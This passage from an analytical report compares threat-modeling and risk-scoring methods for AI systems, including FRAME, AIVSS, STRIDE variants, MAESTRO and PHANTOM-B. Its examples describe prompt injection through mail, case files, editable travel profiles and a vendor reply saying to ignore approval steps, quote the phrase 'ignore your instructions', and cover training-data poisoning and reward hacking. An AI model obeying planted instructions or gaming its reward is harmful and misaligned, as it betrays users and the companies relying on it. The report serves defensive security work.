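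Many factors hardly varied between the 56 attacks. Under CVSS, 55 were classed as network attacks, and under SSVC, 53 were classed as having a proof of concept. Most DREAD damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9. For five of the seven attack types, the coefficient of variation for damage (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 10%. Reproducibility ratings varied more, with a coefficient of up to 21%, for prompt injection. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing scales are inadequate for such attacks.

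Low variation in the scores doesn't prove this. If nearly all attacks on online models arrive over a network, a scale that rates them all as network attacks is accurate, but that rating doesn't help rank them. The study had no independent ranking to compare the scores with, and averaging three raters' scores tends to narrow the spread. It also scored attacks in general, while a company ranks threats to a particular system, where access and possible damage may differ much more.

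The scales also differed in how well they separated the attacks. The eight poisoning attacks ranged from 5.3 to 9.3 on CVSS (medium to critical), but only from 5.8 to 7.8 on DREAD. SSVC gave little help with priorities because it rated 19 of 24 attacks "Immediate", across poisoning, membership inference and white-box jailbreaks, which rely on access to the model's internals.

With rating tables, a small difference in scores can change the risk level. One membership inference attack had a likelihood of 6.4 and an impact of 5.6, and another had 5.9 for both. The products are almost equal, but the OWASP table counts anything from 6 upwards as high, so the first attack was a high risk and the second a medium one. Raters can easily differ by more than the half point between the two likelihoods. Their damage ratings for a jailbreak that uses images, for example, ranged from 5 to 8.

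### Once in a million, 2,000 times a day

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for massively scaled systems, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends prioritizing threats by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. For example, human reviewers might handle rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automated controls.

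Suppose an assistant handles two billion interactions a day and leaks private data in one in a million. That makes 2,000 leaks a day. A team that saw "one in a million" and ticked "unlikely" would be badly wrong, but its mistake would be to read a chance per use as a chance per day. The multiplication still works if the team includes the number of uses:

Expected daily loss = interactions per day × chance per interaction × harm per failure

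If each leak does €500 of harm, the expected loss is €1 million a day. A minor formatting error might occur in one in a thousand interactions and waste ten cents' worth of the user's time, for an expected loss of €200,000 a day. Multiplying probability by harm therefore correctly ranks the rare leak above the common error. With only 2,000 interactions a day, the expected losses would be €1 and €0.20, so the leak would still be five times as bad. The number of interactions affects how much the company should spend on the two problems, but not which is worse.

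Microsoft's alternative needs the same conversion. In a system with two billion interactions a day, even a failure that happens once in a million interactions would give human reviewers 2,000 cases a day. Ranking by impact alone also leaves equally severe threats tied.

The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the likelihood of a deliberate attack, because someone who finds an input that triggers the leak can send it repeatedly. The team has to estimate how many people could find such an input and would want to use it, which is much harder than counting failures in a log.

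A better reason to treat some severe threats separately is that expected loss doesn't show whether a company could survive them. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 of losing €10 billion has the same expected loss, €1 million a year, as 2,000 yearly losses of €500. The company could pay for the small losses out of its income but might not survive the large one. It would also have too little data to tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 1,000, and the expected loss at one in 1,000 is ten times higher. A team can reasonably set strict limits on such catastrophes and rank the remaining threats by expected loss.

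### Accepting the risk that remains

Ordinary threat modeling leaves some risks in place, contrary to another claim in Microsoft's guidance, that traditional threat modeling assumes "risks can be 100% mitigated". Accepting a risk is one of the four standard responses in Shostack's framework, and Marchal and colleagues count measures that only limit the damage as controls. SSVC's "Defer" outcome leaves a vulnerability in place for now. Teams would also have less need to rank threats if they expected to eliminate all of them.

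Residual risk is the risk left after a team has applied its controls. Microsoft is right that it matters more for some flaws in AI systems, such as prompt injection, which has no complete fix. Because the team can't mark such a threat as resolved, it has to estimate how much each control helps and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### FRAME

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, developed a scoring method for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. It works in five steps:

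1. The user chooses one kind of attacker and fills in a questionnaire about the model, what this attacker can see and change, and how serious each kind of harm would be. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. The answers about access and harm become numbers from 0 to 1.
2. A prepared table lists the conditions each attack requires and the harm it can do. The software multiplies the scores for the required conditions, converts the results to a logarithmic scale and rescales them so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
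3. The software looks up the attack's success rate in a dataset of published experiments. If no experiment matches the system exactly, it uses a weighted average of looser matches.
4. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood, separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as stickers on road signs. It then combines the two. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, the overall likelihood is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6.
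5. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10, caps the score at 10, and ranks the attacks.

FRAME still multiplies impact by likelihood, but its inputs are better. A team that has never heard of model extraction can answer questions about access, and the success rates come from experiments instead of the team's guesses.

One of the test systems scores product reviews on a shopping site, and the chosen attacker poses as a buyer. FRAME gave its highest score, 5.984, to an attack in which the buyer submits variations of a review and watches how prominently the site displays each one. Evasion using a copied model scored 5.593. Two attacks that slow the system down and one that extracts the model scored between 2.6 and 2.9. The system's owners agreed that manipulated reviews were the greatest danger and expected users or administrators to notice delays quickly.

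Shapira and colleagues evaluated FRAME on six real systems, including an e-mail malware classifier and a satellite communication system. Developers and researchers who worked with each system consistently agreed with the rankings. Three experts in adversarial machine learning gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But everyone saw FRAME's ranking before judging it, which may have influenced them. The evaluation would have been stronger if the experts had ranked the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking, and if the researchers had compared FRAME's results with those of DREAD or CVSS. The experts also wanted a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may expose attacks that need many.

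The success rates are less reliable than they appear. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in the dataset, and more than 80% of the recorded attacks target integrity, so there is less evidence about attacks on privacy and availability. A language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 of them gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

The rescaling in step 2 causes another problem. The most feasible attack always scores 1, so a well-protected system and an exposed one can have the same top feasibility score. This doesn't matter when a team ranks attacks on one model, but Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company with several models could merge the models' lists in order of severity. The merged list could then rank a difficult attack on one model above an easy attack on another.

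FRAME can also estimate residual risk. Shapira and colleagues multiply an attack's original score by its new success rate. In their example, an attack scores 6.0, and retraining the model on adversarial inputs cuts its success rate to 30%, so the residual risk is 6.0 × 0.3 = 1.8. But the original score already includes the attack's earlier success rate, so this method exaggerates the benefit of retraining. If a digital attack succeeded 80% of the time before retraining, its score should fall only to 6.0 × 0.3/0.8 = 2.25.

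### New scores for agents and jailbreaks

OWASP is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. It released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The formula starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*

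*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors include whether the agent can act without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps a memory. *T* is 1 if attackers exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if controls are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

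In OWASP's first example, an attacker gives instructions to an agent that can generate and run code inside a company. With *B* = 9.4, *F* = 9 and *T* = 0.97, the score is 9.9 before any controls. A minor flaw with *B* = 2 and the same *F* and *T* would score 9.0, which also counts as critical. The formula can therefore make almost every flaw in a powerful agent critical. OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent when its powers contribute most of the score. This is sensible, but a team with twenty critical flaws still has to decide which to fix first.

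OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning their order matters but the distances between them don't, and that teams shouldn't average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. But the AIVSS formula adds up ten ratings as if the distances between them were equal.

OWASP limits *M* because, in its view, no control can remove all of an agent's residual risk. The strongest control lowers the score by a third, which would reduce the 9.9 in the example to 6.6. A control that stopped every attack in testing, as FIDES did on AgentDojo, would lower the score no further. OWASP calls the limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

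Some organizations are developing separate severity scales for jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft of one on June 30, 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reported a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's proposal grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. CVSS does not score unlocked capabilities, because it measures harm through the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected systems.

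## Do the frameworks cover failures that no attacker causes?

A fraud filter can refuse an honest customer's payment, and an assistant can give its user a wrong answer, without anyone attacking either system. The question "What can go wrong?" is broad enough to include such failures, but STRIDE's categories mostly lead analysts to look for attackers. Practitioners disagree about whether a security threat model should include failures that no attacker causes.

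### Microsoft's six unintentional failures

The 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues contains eleven attacks and six failures that they call unintentional. They define these failures as cases where a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Some of the six concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
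|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The reward differs from what the designers wanted | A cleaning robot earns points for seeing no dirt and covers its camera |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot knocks over a vase because it earns a reward only for moving a box |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | A system that learned to avoid lava in a simulation fails when researchers move the lava slightly |
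| Natural adversarial examples | The model gets an unaltered input wrong | A husky classifier mistakes an ordinary photo of a wolf for a husky |
| Common corruption | Everyday distortions mislead the model | Fog or noise in images makes recognition much less accurate |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | The wind has blown down a stop sign |

The camera and wolf examples are hypothetical, and the others come from research that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite. "Formally correct" describes the robot with the vase well, because the robot earns its full reward. It describes the fog example less well, because the classifier's answer is wrong even though the program runs as its developers intended.

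Siva Kumar and colleagues record a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability for each attack, but "safety of the system" for all six unintentional failures. Safety is not one of the properties behind STRIDE, so a team that thinks only of attackers may train a car to recognise stop signs with stickers on them and never test a junction where the sign is missing. The missing sign is the more realistic problem, according to research that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite.

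### Bias in the review questions

In his 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack was surprised to find "very little on bias" in this list or in the review questions Marshall and colleagues wrote to accompany it. He had in mind face recognition that works less well for some racial groups and résumé screening that rates racially stereotyped names differently. Of the eight questions about harm to customers, he counted three on trolling or bad publicity. Only one of the eight mentions bias, and its wording, "overtly biased data, such as from trolls", still has the analyst look for someone behaving badly.

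Shostack thought that distributional shift might cover bias but was a poor way to prompt people to look for it, because representative training data can also be biased. Suppose a company trains a résumé screener on past hiring decisions by recruiters who favoured men. The new applicants resemble the old ones, so there is no distributional shift, but the screener still favours men.

He acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* describes a separate method, harms modeling, in which a team considers everyone the product affects, including bystanders. The team then writes statements about harm from deliberate misuse and also from intended use, unintended use and system error, none of which needs an attacker. For filter B, the payments company's fraud model, one statement might be that the model could refuse honest payments from customers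 who move abroad.

Microsoft Design's *Responsible innovation* calls harms modeling the "ethical equivalent" of threat modeling. A company that uses both methods has a good chance of finding the biased screener, but a team that receives only the security questions does not. Shostack thought a little redundancy would help.

### Trust and correctness as assets

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance brings some of these harms into threat modeling itself. It describes three patterns of accidental misuse, which could all affect Maria, the personnel officer with the mail assistant:

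- **Overestimation of intelligence:** Maria asks how much notice an employee must receive and treats the answer as a lawyer's opinion.
- **Unintended use:** She uses the assistant, which the company bought for summarising mail, to rank job applicants.
- **Overreliance:** She copies a wrong date from a summary because nothing in it shows which message the date came from.

Microsoft attributes overreliance mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot. Overreliance is therefore suitable for design-time analysis, since developers could make errors easier to spot by linking each statement in a summary to its source.

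The guidance also counts user safety and user trust as assets, and warns that teams often give too little protection to abstract assets such as trust or correctness. If correct answers are an asset, an innocent mistake can be a threat in the ordinary sense.

However, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* doesn't follow this through. It lists user trust and response correctness among the assets and names overreliance as a challenge, but tells teams to map misuse scenarios "based on adversarial intent". A team that followed these steps literally would list correctness as an asset but consider only people who might attack it. The page does recommend that systems signal uncertainty when they support important decisions, which could help Maria.

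Shostack's *PHANTOM-B*, a 2026 list for language models, covers these failures more directly by giving hallucination, over-reliance and biases a letter each. An analyst who goes through the letters has to consider all three, even if nobody listed correctness as an asset. But Shostack acknowledges that people can disagree about whether an answer is biased. If a model always portrays company directors as white men, someone may reply that most of them are. The team therefore has to agree on a baseline before it can decide whether it has found a threat.

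### How a false verdict spreads

An automated fact-checking system takes a claim, searches for evidence and returns a verdict. In *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026) argue that analysts can't easily use STRIDE to find the risks specific to such systems. They list 32 risks, 17 in normal use and 15 under attack, and arrange them in three stages taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards.

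| Stage | Normal use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | Errors in the design or the model, bad input, outside models or data, normal operation | Malicious input, poisoned evidence, attacks on the model |
| Hazardous situation | Misjudgment, imprecise explanation, prohibited or inappropriate output, unfair output | The same four |
| Harm | Defamation, false rumours, posts made for advertising revenue, information disclosure, overconfidence, infringement of rights, legal violations, encouragement of crime, real-world damage | The same, except overconfidence |

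Suppose a user asks a fact-checking system whether yesterday's earthquake was artificial. The language model hallucinates (the risk factor), and the system returns "true" (the hazardous situation). The user believes the verdict and posts it, which spreads a false rumour (the harm). An attacker can cause the same harm by rewording the claim until the system returns "true", then posting that version with the verdict as an endorsement.

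An attacker who can retry is much more likely to get a wrong verdict than a user who checks a false claim once. If the system wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, the user has a 1% chance of a wrong verdict. An attacker who tries 100 versions of a false claim has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, since 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63, assuming that the errors are independent. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would lower the attacker's chance to about 10%. A limit on repeated queries would also hinder the attacker but would not help the honest user.

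Yajima and colleagues connect the three stages in a fault tree, which has the same form as an attack tree but can include accidental failures. They describe a misjudgment as enough to trigger defamation, but in their scenarios somebody must also post the verdict, so an AND node would be more accurate. It would also show that harm can be prevented at the posting step, where they already suggest warning users that the system can misjudge.

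Overconfidence also belongs at this step, because the attacker's post is persuasive only if readers trust the fact-checking system. Yajima and colleagues treat overconfidence as a final harm and don't describe a version that an attacker causes.

### Comparing the 32 risks with STRIDE

Yajima and colleagues tested their list on DEFAME, an open-source fact-checking system. A language model in DEFAME chooses tools such as web search and image geolocation, summarises the evidence, judges the claim and writes a justification. In their data flow diagram, this pipeline is inside the system boundary, and the tools, search engine and language models are outside it. The diagram also includes the social media site where users post verdicts and the third parties those posts harm.

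With STRIDE, they found threats of every type except repudiation throughout the system, but none at the users. With their own list, they found risk factors in the pipeline and the outside services, hazardous situations in the pipeline, and harms to users and third parties. They conclude that their list identifies harms that STRIDE can't, such as defamation and the spread of false rumours.

Yajima and colleagues are right that none of STRIDE's six categories would make an analyst think of defamation. But the comparison was bound to favour their list, because they had left out threats that STRIDE already finds, such as someone altering a verdict before posting it. They also applied both methods themselves, on paper, without a record of DEFAME's actual failures to check the results against, so we can't tell from the comparison how many real failures either method would find. Their advice to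 use both is sensible, since their list would miss ordinary tampering.

The wider diagram may also have helped. Even without the new list, an analyst who sees arrows from the verdict to social media and from there to the people in the post could well ask how a false verdict would affect those people.

### A choice of scope or a defect?

One defence of STRIDE is that other methods should handle accidents. The Threat Modeling Manifesto limits threat modeling to security and privacy. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) state that their guide to rating the severity of attacks on models "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors", although the research behind it also covers accidents. Safety engineers have hazard analysis, which looks for situations that could cause harm whether or not anyone intends it, and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which Mauri and Damiani borrowed for their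 version of STRIDE. On this view, a STRIDE analysis that misses a biased résumé screener is not defective, because that failure is outside its scope.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft by the web standards body's Security Interest Group, instead adopts "the broadest definition of threat", includes human error and takes its questions about stakeholders from Microsoft's harms modeling. But the guide also warns that readers can't absorb huge tables of threats and recommends a short, carefully chosen set. These aims conflict, because a team that also considers accidents has to leave out more threats to keep the list short.

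Security guidance has also defined threats broadly for years. According to Rolling Thunder Security, NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment distinguishes adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental sources of threat. An employee who deletes data by mistake counts as an accidental source.

The stronger argument for including accidents applies specifically to trained models. Microsoft reported in 2019 that models are "largely unable to discern between malicious input and benign anomalous data". The Shostack + Friends Blog points out that ordinary use of a language model inevitably produces, by accident, the kind of small changes that perturbation attacks rely on. An honest user may therefore type the same input that an attacker would search for. Microsoft's current severity classification accordingly attributes objectionable content to "system malfunctions or malicious use".

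### One wrong label, two causes

Suppose the payments company labels 10,000 past payments to train filter B, and one fraudulent gift card purchase gets the label "honest". A clerk may have misread the file, or a fraudster's accomplice may have chosen the label on purpose. In both cases, the model learns the same thing, and the company can catch the wrong label by having a second person check some of the labels.

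This is a reason not to divide the work strictly between security and safety teams. If the security team considers only accomplices who corrupt training data deliberately, and the safety team considers only tired clerks who do so by mistake, both need the same check, and each may assume that the other is doing it. *PHANTOM-B* avoids this problem for language models by covering accidental and intentional bad training data in a single entry.

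The effects of the two causes differ more when many labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and 200 of the 10,000 purchases are gift card frauds. If clerks make mistakes at random, about two of the 200 frauds will have the wrong label, and the model can still learn the pattern from the rest. An accomplice who can change 100 labels will choose them all from those 200, so half of the frauds will be labeled honest. The error rate is 1% in both cases, so a safety review that measured only this rate would miss the attack.

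An experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite had a similar result. Researchers added malicious samples to a dataset for predicting doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the dose changed by about 75% for half the patients.

Innocent mistakes can also cluster. A clerk who misunderstands the rules might mark every gift card purchase as honest, and nobody could tell from the labels alone whether this was deliberate. The company would have to find out who assigned the labels and why, because the remedies differ. It can give a mistaken clerk better instructions, but it has to remove an accomplice's access, check what else the accomplice changed and expect another attempt. Marshall and colleagues therefore want teams to be able to tell anomalous data from malicious data.

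Both positions are partly right in the case of the wrong label. Its consequences are the same whether someone caused it by mistake or on purpose, but its likelihood and remedy differ. Yajima and colleagues likewise list different risk factors for accidents and attacks, but the same hazardous situations and nearly the same harms. A team could therefore analyse the consequences of a wrong prediction once and its causes twice, first for mistakes and then for attacks.

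Other failures are easier to divide between specialists. An honest shop has no reason to test whether a customer's record was in filter B's training data, so membership inference can stay with the security team. The résumé screener's bias arises without an attacker, and a team that knows employment law may handle it better.

Some accidental errors give attackers an opportunity. Language models sometimes invent web addresses, and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research unit, found about 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered. An attacker could register one and wait for a model to send users there. If a safety reviewer records an invented address only as a minor inaccuracy, the security team may never hear of it.

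## Do versions adapted to AI find more than the originals?

Adapted methods probably find more AI-specific threats, because their developers have added attacks that STRIDE leaves out. The evidence is weak, however, because most studies apply an adapted method without applying the original to the same system. In the most direct comparison, from 2026, an adapted method found all ten known AI flaws in a test application, while Microsoft's STRIDE tool found none. But the adapted method also found many more ordinary flaws, so its AI material can't be the only reason it did better.

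### STRIDE on conventional software

STRIDE users miss many threats in conventional systems too, so an adapted version could improve on the original and still miss many. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, 57 students overlooked about two-thirds of the threats to a newspaper publisher's system. The researchers also measured speed and accuracy. Precision is the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall is the share of applicable threats that a team found.

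| | First two years (41 students) | Third year (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The third-year students analysed a version of the system with access controls, and their diagrams were more than three times as large. In the first two years, documenting the threats took about as long as finding them, which reduced the rate to 0.9 threats per hour.

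Recall varied far more between teams than between years, ranging from 13% to 96% in the first two years. Teams that worked longer did not find more. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and most seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Because teams using the same method differed so much, a study with only a few users can't easily show that one method is better than another.

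STRIDE can still be useful when recall is low. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after the analysis. Before it, they assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they had reached the real system.

### What the adapted methods keep and change

The main adaptations also include *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), a method for software that uses AI, and MAESTRO, a method for AI agents introduced in Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025). ADMIn is named after attacks on datasets, models and inputs.

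| Method | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ThreatFinderAI | The data flow diagram and trust boundaries | Adds 72 symbols for AI assets and looks up attacks on them in three catalogues |
| ADMIn | Going through a diagram step by step | Uses a diagram of the development process and its own list of attacks |
| ASTRIDE | The diagram and all six STRIDE categories | Adds a category for attacks on agents and automates the analysis |
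| STRIDE-AI (2026) | The six STRIDE letters | Gives each letter a meaning specific to AI |
| MAESTRO | Ideas from STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN | Organises threats by seven layers of an agent system |
| PHANTOM-B | The four questions, the diagram, and STRIDE for the whole system | Adds eight prompts for the language-model parts |

ThreatFinderAI has the best evidence that people without security training can use it. Von der Assen and colleagues had four experts analyse a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on the data, and the experts found 44 threats. Seven people with no security knowledge then analysed the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had identified all the relevant threats, including a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets.

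This looks much better than the students' recall of 36%, but the task was easier. ThreatFinderAI suggests threats and its users choose among them, while the students had to work out how each entry in a threat tree applied. The users also had to discard less relevant suggestions, and von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many wrong ones the users kept. Nobody analysed the platform with STRIDE, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI symbols and catalogues helped more than an ordinary checklist would have.

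In a second test, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters. Its main goal was to keep customer data confidential, and the tool narrowed ten assets down to four. One of these was the case files, which came from an outside service. The team set them aside because they weren't critical to the company. But text from the files could enter the model's prompt, so anyone able to write in a file could try to plant instructions there, as the stranger did in Maria's mail. The firm planned to have a person check every letter, which would limit the damage. Still, a team that focuses on protecting sensitive data can overlook other inputs that an attacker would use to reach it.

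ADMIn departs furthest from the data flow diagram. A team using it starts with a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from gathering requirements to monitoring the deployed model, and deletes the steps its project doesn't have. It then checks each remaining step against the list of attacks. The last step, assigning the attacks to STRIDE categories, is optional, and Kumar and colleagues skipped it in both their case studies.

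One case study covered an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. Its data and software were public, so theft wasn't a concern, but an attacker could poison the source of its training data or submit misleading images. The other covered a program that detects potholes. The team ruled out interception because the developers trusted their cloud provider. It also ruled out denial of service because only known clients could use the program, but that reason is weak, since a known client can also misbehave, like the dishonest shop that attacks filter B.

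Kumar and colleagues intend ADMIn partly for organisations that buy AI software. But they relied on the developers in both case studies, and a buyer may not know how a supplier cleaned its data or tuned its model.

ASTRIDE's extra letter, A, covers attacks such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe tool calls. Three models that can read images examine the system diagram, and a fourth combines their findings. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 synthetic records, each with a diagram and a list of its threats. In an example diagram, one model found only prompt injection before training, but afterwards it also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call.

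Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate. Their evidence is training statistics and a few example diagrams. They neither report what share of threats ASTRIDE found nor compare it with ordinary STRIDE.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO's layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes MAESTRO as extending established frameworks with considerations specific to AI. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies it to a network-monitoring agent and argues that STRIDE and PASTA can't trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools.

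STRIDE-per-element makes such paths hard to see, but dividing a system into layers can too. If a false note in an agent's memory later leads to a harmful tool call, the memory and the tool may belong to different layers, and someone still has to connect them.

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), a guide by the security company Bishop Fox, compares STRIDE and MAESTRO on an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox considers STRIDE sufficient here because an ordinary program doing the same job would face much the same threats. This is true only if nobody can write instructions into the database. If employees can edit their own profiles, one could add a line telling the agent to show other people's profiles. The agent might follow that instruction, while an ordinary program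 would treat it as text.

The next version of the agent books flights through outside vendors, and Bishop Fox analyzes it layer by layer. In one threat, a vendor's reply contains an instruction to ignore the approval steps. In another, a false entry in a company file leads the agent to treat a particular vendor as preferred. Both threats are realistic, and an analyst working from the six STRIDE names might not think of them.

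The layers can be as hard to tell apart as the STRIDE categories. Bishop Fox lists an agent with too many privileges under security and compliance, but later puts excessive access to the approval database under deployment and infrastructure. It notes that STRIDE would class the second as tampering. A team can remove the unnecessary access whichever label it chooses. Bishop Fox sensibly recommends using both methods without worrying much about following either strictly.

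### PHANTOM-B

Adam Shostack wrote a standard textbook on threat modeling with STRIDE, but in July 2026 he published a separate list, PHANTOM-B, for language models. Each letter in the name prompts a question about the parts of a system that use a language model.

| Letter | Threat | What the team asks |
|---|---|---|
| P | Prompt injection | How could someone get instructions into the text the model reads? |
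| H | Hallucination | What happens if the model gets facts, arithmetic or common sense wrong more often than we hope? |
| A | Anthropomorphization | Are we expecting the model to behave as a person would? |
| N | Non-explainability | Who will need a reason for the output, and can we give one? |
| T | Training issues | What if the training data is bad, by accident or on purpose? |
| O | Over-reliance | What does the model decide or control without anyone checking? |
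| M | Missing security engineering | Have we done the ordinary security work on the whole system? |
| B | Biases | Which biases does the model have, and can we accept them for this use? |

Shostack illustrates prompt injection with an expense system. An employee adds to an expense claim a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve out-of-policy expenses than to argue with her staff. If the model decides alone, it might approve a stay at the Ritz. The story contains no obvious command, so a filter for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would not catch it.

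The less familiar letters mostly concern the people who design and use the system. Under A, a team might notice that it has written "do not reveal salaries" in the prompt and expects the model to obey as an employee would. Under N, a company that screens job applicants with a model must be able to explain why it chose one person over another. Shostack warns against asking the model, because it may give a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached the result. Under T, he cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to change the behaviour of models of very different sizes.

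Shostack wrote a new list partly because STRIDE doesn't always reveal threats specific to language models, and he thinks a single-purpose tool can do this better. In *Why PHANTOM-B?* (Shostack, 2026), he adds that teams already have more information than they can use. Lists such as the OWASP Top 10 describe what goes wrong with language models in general, but he wants teams to ask what could go wrong in their own system.

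His colleague Adrienne Dandy describes the company's experience with clients in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* (2026). Engineers would spend an afternoon on an AI catalogue and keep finding threats they already knew or had covered with STRIDE. Other entries were too academic to act on. PHANTOM-B therefore leaves conventional threats to STRIDE, and the M in its name is a reminder to deal with them. Shostack also left out defences, partly because they change faster than the threats.

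He intends the letters as prompts rather than categories, and accepts that some threats won't fit under any of them. This avoids the problem analysts have with evasion, which different authors have placed in four STRIDE categories. A team using PHANTOM-B only needs to think of the threat, and it doesn't matter whether H or O prompted it.

PHANTOM-B is for teams that use a language model rather than train one, and it has no letter for model extraction or membership inference, so the company behind filter B would need another list.

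Shostack writes that a team can apply PHANTOM-B in under an hour, and that he developed and validated it with large cloud companies and major banks. The white paper reports no results from that work. He rates PHANTOM-B low in effort and MAESTRO very hard to learn, but he sells training in his own methods.

### Three adapted methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three adapted methods to the small company's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. They chose the methods from eight studies left after screening 337 search results. The three were ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI, and a framework for AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) that combines STRIDE with known attacks on machine learning.

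Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that three of the system's ten processes use language models, but they analyse four, along with the data flows in and out of them. The four read PDF attachments, process validated e-mails, prepare customer records and write the reports. The researchers compared the threats each method found with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

| OWASP category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
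|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
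| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

All three methods missed five of the nine applicable categories. Excessive agency means a model has more freedom or rights than its task requires. Supply chain vulnerabilities include a compromised model or library from a supplier, which matters to a company that doesn't build its own models. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues think the methods lack both the symbols and the catalogue entries needed to identify supply chain threats.

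The study's method may have lowered the scores. The study examined only the processes that use models and the adjacent flows, where a supplier's library would not appear. It also left a category blank when the match with a threat wasn't clear, so a more generous reader might have counted some threats that it didn't.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including how well it identified AI threats and how little effort it would take. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. The developers asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticket system.

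The developers' ratings are poor evidence of which method finds more. They rated the AIaaS framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats and for revealing threats they would have missed. Yet only ADMIn had found prompt injection, which one developer called "a real eye-opener". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because a third of it concerns attacks on models, and the company doesn't develop models. The developers also hadn't used the methods, so they could only guess how much effort each would take.

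The most important limitation is that nobody analysed the system with unmodified STRIDE. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues start from the view that STRIDE is insufficient for generative AI and compare the three adapted methods only with each other, so the study can't show that any of them improves on the original.

Ordinary STRIDE might even have found as much as the AIaaS framework. The framework found three OWASP categories, each with a close counterpart in STRIDE: information disclosure, tampering and denial of service. The researchers note that analysts can treat data poisoning as tampering. An analyst using STRIDE might also have found excessive agency by asking about elevation of privilege, or a leaked system prompt by asking about information disclosure. A STRIDE group could have shown whether a real analyst would have done so.

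### Grading a method against its own list

A coverage score depends on the list that researchers use as the answer key:

Coverage = entries on the list that the method finds / all entries on the list

A method can get a perfect score before anyone has used it to analyse a system if its designers built it from the same list that is used to grade it. For example, a method with a catalogue of ten attacks can score 10 out of 10 when researchers grade it against those ten. But if a system has eight real weaknesses and the catalogue includes only five of them, someone who reports every attack in the catalogue will miss three weaknesses and raise five false alarms.

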